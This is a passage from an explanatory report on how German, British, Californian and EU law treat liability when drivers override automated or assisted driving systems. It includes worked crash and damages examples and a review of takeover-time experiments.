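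The Road Traffic Act also requires that the driver be able to override or deactivate the system at any time. Regulation 157 lets the system suppress a pull on the wheel that is about to cause a collision, so the driver can't always override it. Such a car probably still complies with the Act if the driver can still switch the system off, because the wording is "override or deactivate".

Under German law, the same person is the driver before and after an override. The override ends that person's permission to look away, and a court can judge their conduct from then on as ordinary driving.

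In Germany, the victim's compensation depends very little on who counts as the driver. The keeper must pay for damage the car causes in operation, without proof of fault, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. The keeper can generally avoid liability only in cases of force majeure, and a software error normally doesn't qualify because it is part of the risk of running the car. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For crashes caused by automated driving functions, the law doubles the cap on strict liability for death and injury to €10 million.

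The driver is also liable, but only if they were at fault. The law presumes fault, so the driver has to prove that they took proper care. Level 3 cars must record when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over, which gives both sides some evidence.

An insurer that has paid the victim can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The German Bundestag's Research Services report that these claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the car's data.

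### A supervisor who does not drive

In 2021 Germany added sections 1d to 1l for vehicles that can perform the driving task in a defined operating area "without a person driving the vehicle" (translation by the Library of Congress, 2021). The law creates a new role called technical supervision, held by a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres but doesn't have to watch the journey continuously.

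If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe stop. Passengers can deactivate the system at any time, but the vehicle then makes the safe stop itself, as under the EU rules.

Supervisors have to assess the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, switch the system off as soon as it signals the need, and contact the passengers after a safety stop. A supervisor who negligently fails in these duties is liable under general tort law, without the presumption of fault that applies to drivers. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure someone supervises it. A private owner would struggle to meet these duties, though a transport company could manage them.

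These sections leave a gap for ordinary traffic offences. The vehicle's equipment must be able to obey the rules addressed to drivers, and the keeper must make sure the other rules are followed. But if the software runs a red light, the sections don't appear to make anyone liable for the fine in the driver's place. This has mattered little in practice so far, because no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit in late April 2026.

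### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who sits in a position to control an authorised vehicle while its system drives is a "user-in-charge". This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, an immunity that covers speeding, signalling and causing death by dangerous driving.

The user-in-charge remains the driver for anything the immunity doesn't cover. A drunk user-in-charge can still be guilty of a drink-driving offence, because the immunity excludes offences relating to the driver's condition and qualifications. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) add that the user must stay awake, keep children in seat belts and not use their phone. Someone who climbs into the back while the car is driving itself may commit a new offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed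 oversight.

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for ensuring that it drives safely and lawfully. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence with a human in control, the government can fine the entity, order it to compensate road users, or suspend the authorisation. These are regulatory penalties, not criminal convictions. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems.

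After a transition demand, the immunity lasts until the end of the transition period, which must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period and alert the user when it ends. After that, a user who hasn't taken over can be guilty of offences as a driver, unless the car breaks the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user.

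British law is more lenient to the user than German law. A British user can take all the time the car allows to resume control, and the Act makes no exception to the user's protection for ignoring an obvious problem before a demand. The difference matters most when software fails without detecting the failure, because only German law makes the human a backup in that case. The German duty could save lives, but it requires people to notice problems in a task that the law lets them stop watching.

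No driver in Britain can rely on the immunity yet. At the end of May 2026 the authorisation scheme in Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* was not in force, and only an authorised vehicle can have a user-in-charge. Both Houses of Parliament must also approve a statement of safety principles before the government can authorise any vehicle. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the full Act working in the second half of 2027.

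### The insurer pays first

Since April 2021, Part 1 of Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 has made the insurer liable for compensating victims when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Victims don't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely.

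The person in the driver's seat can also claim, whereas ordinary liability insurance pays only the people a driver injures. The insurer owes the person in charge nothing if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate. The policy may also exclude an insured person's own losses if they knowingly skipped a safety-critical software update. Once the insurer has settled, it can recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

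German and British victims both get paid before anyone works out who was at fault. German strict liability covers any car in operation, while the British rule applies only if the car was "driving itself", which the 2018 Act defines as a mode in which no individual is controlling the vehicle or needs to monitor it. After an override, a British victim may therefore have to establish whether the car was still driving itself, which a German victim never has to do.

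### California and other American states

American states set their own traffic laws, and they differ on who counts as the driver when software is driving. Florida treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged. That rule alone doesn't identify a person whom police can ticket. A 2017 Texas law instead made the system's owner the operator for the purposes of traffic law, whether or not the owner was in the car. This works well for a robotaxi company, but it is harsh on a private owner who can't see or change the software.

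AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a copy of the enacted text in an archive of AI laws, defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, whoever causes the autonomous technology to engage. A person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is therefore the operator both before and after an override.

AB 1777 also created notices of noncompliance, which police have been able to issue since July 2026. The officer records the time, place and number plate for a violation committed while the system is engaged. In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the registration papers are kept or gives it to the company's representative. The manufacturer must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous, according to California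 DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The statute sets no fine for the violation cited in a notice, and the manufacturer may dispute it. Asche (2026), in the law firm overview *Autonomous Vehicles*, overstates AB 1777 by describing it as making manufacturers or operators liable for violations. Critics quoted by Land Line complained that the law didn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice. The DMV has since partly addressed this complaint. According to The Washington Times (2026), the department will investigate each notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if it can't fix the problem. Losing its permit would be far worse for a robotaxi company than a fine.

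An earlier version of AB 1777, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, had a clearer rule. Police would have had to cite the manufacturer whenever the system was engaged, even with someone in the driver's seat, and the driver whenever it wasn't. The enacted law contains neither requirement. If a Level 3 car speeds with its owner in the driver's seat, the law lets police notify the manufacturer but doesn't protect the owner from a ticket.

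### A crash two seconds after an override

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself at 90 km/h on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads a book. The car detects roadworks and issues a transition demand. Four seconds later, that person takes the wheel and steers hard enough to override the system, which switches off. Two seconds after that, the car hits a stationary maintenance lorry and injures a worker.

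| Moment | Germany | Britain, once the 2024 Act applies | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| System is driving | User is the driver but may look away | User is immune for the way the car drives; the self-driving entity answers for it | Person in the driver's seat is the operator; police can send the manufacturer a notice |
| Car issues the demand | Driver must take over without culpable delay | Immunity continues until the transition period ends | AB 1777 sets no number of seconds |
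| Driver overrides | Still the driver, and may no longer look away | No longer a user-in-charge | Still the operator; notices don't cover new violations |
| Crash two seconds later | Keeper's insurer pays; driver must disprove fault | Driver may keep the immunity, depending on how they drove after taking over | No specific rule |

Under German law, the keeper's insurer pays the injured worker whether the software, the driver or neither was at fault. The driver's position is less certain, because a court would have to decide whether four seconds was a culpable delay for someone who was lawfully reading, and whether the driver took proper care in the last two seconds. In a criminal case the prosecution would have to prove negligence, since the presumption of fault applies only to compensation.

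Of the three, only Britain has a rule written for offences that follow a handover. Section 47(3) of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends the driver's immunity past the handover if the offence results from something the car did while it was driving. The driver loses that immunity if the offence also results from their own conduct after taking over and that conduct fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver, but the four seconds before the override don't count against them.

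That standard is hard to apply to the last two seconds. At 90 km/h the car covers 50 m in that time. Braking at 7 m/s² from the instant of the override would have stopped it in about 45 m, just short of the lorry. If the driver had needed half a second to find the pedal, the car would have hit the lorry at about 36 km/h. A prosecutor could argue that a careful driver brakes at once. The defence could answer that a careful driver who has just looked up from a book first has to work out what is happening. Under the Act, a court judges the driver's conduct "in the circumstances", which should allow the second argument, but the court would need evidence on how quickly people can work out what is happening.

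The burden of proof is also partly unclear. A defendant must prove that they were a user-in-charge at the relevant time and that the transition period hadn't expired, but the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has no express rule on who must prove that the driving after the handover was careful. This matters for strict offences such as speeding. If the software hands over control at 90 km/h just after entering a 60 km/h zone, the driver is immediately speeding, even if they slow down gently and promptly. Section 47(3) seems designed to protect that driver, but a court may have to decide which side must prove that the driving was careful.

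Compensation for the British worker depends on how a court reads the 2018 Act. The car wasn't driving itself when it hit the lorry. But the Act also covers accidents that an automated vehicle partly caused, and a late demand from the software could be such a cause. If the court read the rule narrowly, the worker would have to prove that the driver was careless or the car was defective, and might get nothing if neither was true. The broad reading seems better, since Parliament wanted victims to avoid this kind of dispute.

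California's law, AB 1777, settles the least. Police can't issue a notice for a violation that began after the system disengaged, and the law doesn't address a violation that the software set up and the driver completed. The worker would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. The manufacturer must carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, which helps with payment but doesn't determine who is liable.

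It is less clear who counts as the driver if the override doesn't switch the system off. Under Regulation 157, a driver who brakes without holding the wheel controls the speed while the software keeps steering. To count as a user-in-charge in Britain, a person must not be "controlling" the vehicle. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines this as controlling the vehicle's motion, but doesn't specify whether controlling only the speed is enough. Each authorisation must specify how the system engages and disengages, so the government could settle much of this when it approves a car. In Germany the person is the driver either way, and a court would only have to consider what they did with the brake.

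The result is more predictable when the software blocks a person's pull on the wheel. The person hasn't gained control of the car's motion, so in Britain they should keep their immunity. In Germany they would still be the driver but could probably disprove fault.

### Which carmakers accept responsibility

A draft Chinese traffic law would make the carmaker liable for violations and crashes that happen while a Level 3 system is active, according to Huang (2026) in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, published on 27 August. During automated driving, this rule would be simpler than German law. Because it depends on the system being active, it would still need a further provision for a crash two seconds after an override. The draft's wording may change before any law takes effect.

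A few carmakers have offered to take responsibility without being legally required to. Volvo said in October 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, although it had no such car on sale. In 2022 American motoring journalists reported that Mercedes-Benz would accept legal responsibility for a car while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was driving.

A company's promise to pay damages can help a driver who is sued, but it doesn't change who the law treats as the driver, and it doesn't bind a prosecutor. If the promise covers only the time when the system is driving, liability for the seconds after an override is still open to dispute.

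Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the main sellers of Level 3 systems covered by the German rules, announced in early 2026 that they would leave the systems out of their updated flagship models, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Germany had approved two such systems, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot at up to 95 km/h and BMW's Personal Pilot L3 at up to 60 km/h. Each cost about €6,000 extra.

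BMW said customer demand was too low to justify the cost. The system needed expensive sensors and computers, and drivers could use it only in limited conditions. Press reports gave a similar reason for Mercedes-Benz's decision to pause Level 3 and turn to more capable Level 2 systems.

Neither company's reported reasons included liability, which the National Law Review advisory had cited as a reason for some carmakers' retreat from Level 3. Liability may still have played a part, since companies rarely admit to worrying about lawsuits. But a €6,000 option that works only on some motorways, and in BMW's case only up to 60 km/h, would be hard to sell under any liability rule. The Level 2 replacement can steer the car in more places, but drivers using it are no longer legally allowed to look away.

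## Product liability law in Europe and the United States

Someone injured by a car under software control can usually claim from the driver, the keeper or an insurer, but may also be able to sue the manufacturer. Suing the manufacturer matters most to victims whose losses exceed the driver's insurance, and to injured drivers, who may have nobody else to sue.

In both Europe and the United States, the claimant has to prove that the car was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They generally don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, although many American courts use much the same test for a defective design as for carelessness.

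Because the driver can override the software, the manufacturer can argue that a car isn't defective if the driver can correct its mistakes, that the driver's failure to do so caused the crash, or at least that the driver should bear most of the damages. But overrides can also help the claimant. If the override mechanism was stiff or confusing, it may itself be the defect. And if hundreds of drivers have had to override the software at the same junction, that is evidence that the software has a fault there and that the manufacturer could have known about it.

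### How American courts judge a design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. An individual item has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, whereas a design defect affects every item made to that design. Faulty driving software usually counts as a design defect, because every car of that model runs the same code.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A manufacturer would argue that buyers of an assisted driving system expect mistakes because they receive in-car instructions to supervise it. A claimant would respond that ordinary buyers don't expect a car to steer toward a concrete barrier, and that a name like Autopilot raised their expectations.

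The consumer expectations test works badly when consumers don't know how safe a technology should be. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. A case about a car steering toward a barrier might qualify, but one about the timing of a takeover alert probably wouldn't.

Under the usual form of the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Texas requires the claimant to prove that a safer alternative existed. California law is more favorable to claimants, who may use either this test or the consumer-expectations test. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its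 risks.

### An accelerator that cancels automatic braking

Suppose that pressing the accelerator cancels a car's automatic braking, and the only sign of this is a small icon on the dashboard. Over their lifetimes, a million of these cars have 60 serious crashes that the braking would have prevented if the driver hadn't cancelled it. Each crash costs $5 million on average, so these crashes cost $300 per car.

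A claimant might propose a loud warning that the car will not brake. Another option is for the car to ignore a floored pedal for a moment when there is an obstacle straight ahead. That would prevent more crashes but would cause a few others, because some drivers really do need to accelerate out of danger. With invented but plausible figures, the comparison looks like this:

| | Loud warning | Brief suppression of the pedal |
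|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 15 | 40 |
| New crashes caused | 0 | 10 |
| Saving per car from fewer crashes | $75 | $150 |
| Cost per car, including annoyance | $15 | $20 |
| Net benefit per car | $60 | $130 |

Both alternatives are better than the original design, and the claimant needs only one. Suppression looks better than the warning, but its advantage depends on how many new crashes it would cause, which is the hardest figure to estimate. If it caused more than 24, the warning would be the better choice, and if it caused more than 36, suppression would be worse than the original design. The warning adds almost no risk, so a manufacturer would find it harder to justify leaving it out.

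The alternative must also have been able to prevent the claimant's own crash. A loud warning might help a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal, but not one who had passed out, as the driver in the Katy crash said he had. A claimant in that situation would need to argue for suppression and show that the software would otherwise have braked.

Jurors rarely get figures this tidy. Experts for each side dispute the number of crashes, and the best data usually belong to the manufacturer.

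### Warnings, misuse and punishment

A claimant can also argue that the manufacturer failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. This claim is weak if the driver already knew of the danger. The driver at Mountain View had texted a friend about the steering fault, so he might have learned nothing new from a further warning. Many states presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning, but the manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

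A warning doesn't necessarily make up for a bad design. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that many courts follow, manufacturers should design out a risk rather than warn about it where they reasonably can. An on-screen notice telling the driver to pay attention is therefore a poor substitute for a camera that checks whether the driver is doing so.

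Manufacturers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. In Larsen v. General Motors (1968), a federal appeal court rejected General Motors' argument that it had no duty to make cars safe in collisions because cars are not intended to collide. The court reasoned that collisions are a foreseeable result of driving. Looking at a phone while the software steers is also foreseeable. The manufacturer has a stronger defence if a driver hangs a weight on the wheel to defeat the hands-on sensor, but that defence weakens once such devices are widely on sale.

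Punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, require more than a defect. State courts typically ask whether the manufacturer consciously disregarded people's safety, and many states require clear and convincing evidence. Internal data showing that drivers often failed to override in time would be relevant, especially if managers had rejected a cheap remedy. The risk-utility test depends on whether an alternative design was worth its cost, but a memo in which the manufacturer makes that comparison and rejects the alternative can look callous to a jury. Skipping the comparison would be worse for safety and a weak defence.

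### When federal standards displace state claims

A manufacturer may argue that federal law preempts, or displaces, the state-law claim. The federal vehicle safety statute bars states from setting a standard that differs from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance. It also provides that complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court has had to reconcile these provisions.

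Geier v. American Honda (2000) concerned a 1987 Honda Accord with no driver's airbag. The federal standard at the time let manufacturers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints, because the government wanted a mix of devices introduced gradually. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a claim against Honda for not fitting an airbag would obstruct that policy.

Williamson v. Mazda (2011) concerned a minivan that had only a lap belt in one of its inner rear seats, where the federal standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt. This time the Court let the state claim go ahead, because giving manufacturers that choice was not a significant objective of the standard. An option in a federal standard therefore blocks a state claim only if preserving the option was an important part of the policy.

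No federal standard governs how drivers override assisted driving systems, so a state claim has none to conflict with. NHTSA's withdrawal of its brake-throttle proposal probably doesn't block such claims either. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not block a claim over a missing guard.

Once Standard 127 applies, a claimant would be very unlikely to win by arguing that a car should have had an off switch for emergency braking, because the standard prohibits one. A claim about whether pressing the accelerator should interrupt the braking would probably survive, because the standard leaves that choice to manufacturers.

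Complying with federal standards can still help a manufacturer in court. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the product met a mandatory federal standard governing the risk. No such standard governs assisted steering, so the presumption would rarely apply. The lack of federal rules leaves manufacturers free to choose what they sell but more exposed to state juries.

### The EU's new directive

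The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but the court considers what the public is entitled to expect, not what buyers of that car expect. That should help pedestrians, who never agreed to supervise the car. Courts must consider factors including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and any recall, though a recall alone does not create a presumption of defect.

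The directive expressly makes software a product, whether it is built into a car or delivered over a network. A company that develops driving software for a carmaker can therefore be liable alongside the carmaker.

The rules on updates are probably the biggest change for cars. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by software still within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If a carmaker sends out a faulty steering update in 2030 for a car it sold in 2027, it can't escape liability by showing that the car was safe when sold.

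The defence is also unavailable if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have fixed a known steering fault and didn't would have difficulty defending a claim. An owner who negligently fails to install an update may receive less compensation.

Releasing a better version of a product does not by itself show that the old one was defective. Without that rule, manufacturers might hesitate to issue improvements. A similar rule of evidence in US federal courts bars claimants from using a repair made after the injury to prove that the product was defective.

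#### Getting evidence and proving the defect

Claimants who make a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. In a crash case, that evidence might include the steering and pedal logs, the driver-monitoring record and complaints from other owners. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

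A court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The European Parliament and Council treat the lack of a legally required data recorder as such a breach. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and they don't have to explain how an AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

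If a car's driver must apply 80 N at the wheel to override the steering, a claimant in Europe could measure the force, show that it exceeds the 50 N limit in UN Regulation 171, and have the court presume a defect. In the United States, the claimant would need an expert to show that a lower force was feasible and safer.

Neither claimant would win on that defect alone if the driver had been looking at a phone and never touched the wheel, because the stiff override would have made no difference. The car's log would be evidence of that. A claim based on a defective override mainly helps drivers who tried to use the override, and the people they hit. Everyone else has to base their claim on the software's mistake or the driver monitoring.

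Compliance with safety rules counts in the manufacturer's favour but doesn't guarantee that the product is safe enough. Compliance is a full defence only if it caused the defect. Because Regulation 171 requires an accelerator override, a manufacturer could use this defence against a claim that an assisted driving system should have ignored the pedal entirely, but not against a claim that the car should have given a loud warning, which the regulation doesn't prohibit.

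Insurers may benefit from the directive as much as victims do. It lets anyone who has legally taken over a victim's rights bring the claim, so an insurer trying to recover a payout from a manufacturer should be able to use the same presumptions and disclosure orders.

### Which cars and countries the directive covers

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, but that list seems out of date, since Reed Smith gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act.

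At least four of the 27 EU countries are ready for the new Product Liability Directive. In August, the Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament, France had only set up a working group, and Spain had made no known progress. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the government says it will meet the deadline.

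A directive binds governments, not companies, so a victim in a country that has missed the deadline for putting it into national law can't sue a carmaker directly under it. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a judge may be unable to read a disclosure procedure into a statute that has none.

Germany's evidence rules go further than the directive requires by also letting courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities. A third party that refuses may face penalties, but its refusal doesn't create a presumption against the manufacturer.

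Almost every car on European roads still falls under the 1985 rules. Which rules apply depends on when the manufacturer first supplied that particular car on the EU market, so a car supplied to a dealer in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if nobody buys it until January 2027. Victims of crashes involving two identical cars on the same day in 2030 could therefore have different rights.

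Under the 1985 rules, claimants get neither the new presumptions nor the new right to disclosure. They can still argue that faulty built-in software makes the car defective, but those rules left it unclear whether software supplied separately was a product. According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the two systems will run side by side for about ten years because claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market.

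An older car might come under the new EU rules through a software update, because the rules treat a substantially modified product as a new one and an update can be a substantial modification. If a car sold in 2024 gets software in 2027 that lets it drive through cities under supervision, its owner could argue that it has become a new product. The manufacturer might reply that its original risk assessment foresaw the change, which can prevent an update from counting as substantial. The wording allows both arguments, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

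Great Britain still applies its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old directive. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left uncovered

The new directive covers claims against manufacturers and others in the supply chain. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including that of a company that uses AI. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), it would have let courts order disclosure even before a lawsuit began, and presume causation once the claimant had proved the other elements of the claim.

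The Commission saw no prospect of agreement between member states and approved the withdrawal in July 2025. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made it official that October.

The proposal's withdrawal matters most for robotaxi operators and companies that supervise vehicles remotely. If a remote operator carelessly sends a car into a closed road, an injured cyclist may have to prove fault and causation under ordinary national law, without the presumptions the proposal would have introduced. The proposal might not have helped in every such case, because it would have excluded damage that a person caused by making a decision on an AI system's advice. That exclusion could cover an operator who approves a manoeuvre the software suggested.

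The product liability directive also excludes some losses. Only natural persons can claim for their own damage, and the directive doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for work. If a car hits a maintenance lorry just after an override, an injured worker can claim from the carmaker under the directive, but the company that owns the lorry can't.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommended making a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk AI system. It found neither the new directive nor the withdrawn proposal adequate for such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. The gap is smaller for cars than for most other AI products, because in countries like Germany the vehicle's keeper is already liable without proof of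 fault.

### "The driver could have overridden it"

Manufacturers of assisted driving systems have a serious argument that a working override makes the car safe enough. They tell buyers that the system needs a driver to supervise it. Ordinary cruise control will drive into a stationary lorry unless the driver brakes, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it defective. If the law treated every system error that a driver failed to correct as a defect, manufacturers might withdraw systems that help careful drivers.

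But software isn't safe just because the driver could have overridden it, any more than a car with failing brakes is safe because the driver could have used the handbrake. The driver's ability to override is also a weak defence against a claim by a pedestrian, who had no such control. The comparison with cruise control is weaker than it looks, because a driver using cruise control still has to steer and so has a reason to keep watching the road. Software that also steers removes that reason, yet its safety still depends on the driver watching.

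A hypothetical example shows why foreseeable inattention matters. Suppose a fleet's software makes 10,000 dangerous errors. Drivers are watching the road during 9,500 of them and fail to correct one in a thousand, which causes about 10 crashes. They are looking away during the other 500 and fail to correct half, which causes 250 crashes. The manufacturer can truthfully say that an attentive driver would have prevented nearly all of the 260 crashes.

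The manufacturer could also have predicted those crashes before selling any cars. If better monitoring cut the share of errors that occurred while the driver wasn't watching from 5% to 2%, there would be about 110 crashes instead of 260. Each driver was at fault for looking away, but how many looked away depended partly on the car's design.

Both legal systems allow this reply. American courts consider whether misuse was foreseeable, and under the risk-utility test the claimant can offer better monitoring as the alternative design. In the introduction to the new directive, the European Parliament and Council say that foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lack of concentration. They add that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The introduction guides courts but doesn't bind them as the articles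 do.

The reply has limits, because foreseeable inattention doesn't make a product defective if no reasonable measure would reduce it. A manufacturer whose car warns within a few seconds and locks out repeat offenders has a much better defence than one whose car waits three minutes. The remaining 110 crashes might then be the drivers' responsibility alone, unless the software's errors were unreasonable.

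The argument that the driver could have overridden the software is much weaker for an automated driving system, because the manufacturer has told the driver that they may look away. It might still succeed against a driver who ignored a transition demand, which is the system's request that the driver take back control.

A driver's ability to override the software shouldn't normally settle whether the car was defective. It is better evidence of the driver's share of the blame, which courts can take into account when setting damages.

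### Dividing damages of 1,000,000

Suppose a crash causes 1,000,000 dollars or euros in damages. The court finds the car defective and puts 60% of the fault on the driver, who didn't override the software, and 40% on the manufacturer. The driver has only 100,000 in insurance and savings.

If the victim is a bystander, the result depends mainly on whether liability is several or joint. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The manufacturer pays its 400,000, but the driver can pay only 100,000 of the remaining 600,000, so the bystander is 500,000 short. Under joint and several liability, the bystander can collect the full 1,000,000 from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then seek 600,000 from the driver but will get only 100,000, so it bears 900,000.

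If the victim is the driver, the driver's own fault reduces the claim. Under pure comparative fault, which California uses, a driver who is 60% at fault recovers 40% of the damages. Texas bars claimants who are more than 50% responsible. It also makes a defendant jointly liable only if that defendant is more than 50% responsible, with some exceptions.

| Rule | Bystander can collect from manufacturer | Bystander receives in total | Injured driver receives from manufacturer |
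|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, pure comparative fault | 400,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Joint and several liability, pure comparative fault | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Texas | 400,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| EU directive | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Probably 400,000, possibly less |

Some states mix these rules. In California, defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If 700,000 of the bystander's damages were economic, the manufacturer could owe 700,000 plus 40% of the remaining 300,000, or 820,000.

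Under the EU directive, a driver's failure to override does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured bystander, because the manufacturer's liability stays the same when someone else also contributed to the crash. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the compensation from the driver under national law. If the driver is the injured person, a court "may" reduce or refuse compensation because of the driver's own fault. The directive gives no formula for the reduction, so a proportional cut to 400,000 is likely but not certain.

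In Texas, a small change in how the jury divides fault can greatly change what the manufacturer owes. If the jury puts 51% of the fault on the driver, an injured driver gets nothing and the manufacturer owes a bystander 490,000. If it puts 49% on the driver, the manufacturer owes the driver 510,000 and may have to pay a bystander the full 1,000,000. Lawyers on both sides therefore have good reason to spend heavily on evidence about whether the driver had one second or three to override the software.

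## Experiments on whether drivers can take over

Since the early 2010s, researchers have put volunteers in simulators and test cars, let software drive, and timed how long they took to regain control. Most of these experiments begin with an alert, much like a Level 3 car's transition demand. A quick response to an alert is weak evidence that the same person would notice a mistake that triggers no alert, as a Level 2 driver has to.

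### Responding to a request

In 2013 Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. They measured how long each driver took to look up, take hold of the wheel and intervene. Drivers with less warning intervened sooner but drove worse. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports the same pattern in later work and attributes it partly to overreaction.

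Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 studies in 2017 and found an average takeover time of 2.96 s. According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the average was 1.14 s when drivers had three seconds to respond and 3.04 s when they had seven. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times from these studies averaged 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s.

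At 130 km/h a car covers 98 m in 2.72 s. Eriksson and Stanton also measured non-urgent takeovers, which took 1.9 to 25.7 s, and in 25.7 s the same car covers 928 m. The long times don't prove that drivers can't respond faster. The slowest mean in the meta-analysis came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

The best evidence on what causes delay comes from comparisons within the same experiment, which Zhang and colleagues averaged:

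| Change in the experiment | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |

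The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device matters because the car can stop a film on its own screen when it issues a transition demand, but it can't make the driver put down a phone.

Practice complicates the newest experiments because each driver takes over several times. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each driver in a simulator at Delft University of Technology took over nine times while doing a memory task. Every request came within a minute of the automation starting, when the car was travelling at 100 km/h and was seven seconds, or 194 m, from a collision. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a similar series of nine takeovers with varying traffic and distractions. In *When Context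 Dominates* (2026), researchers also varied the hazard, using a pedestrian in some trials and a crash in others. These designs are good for comparing conditions, but participants know what is coming by the third or fourth request, whereas an owner who gets one urgent request a year is more like a participant in the first trial.

### Slow drivers and the ten-second rule

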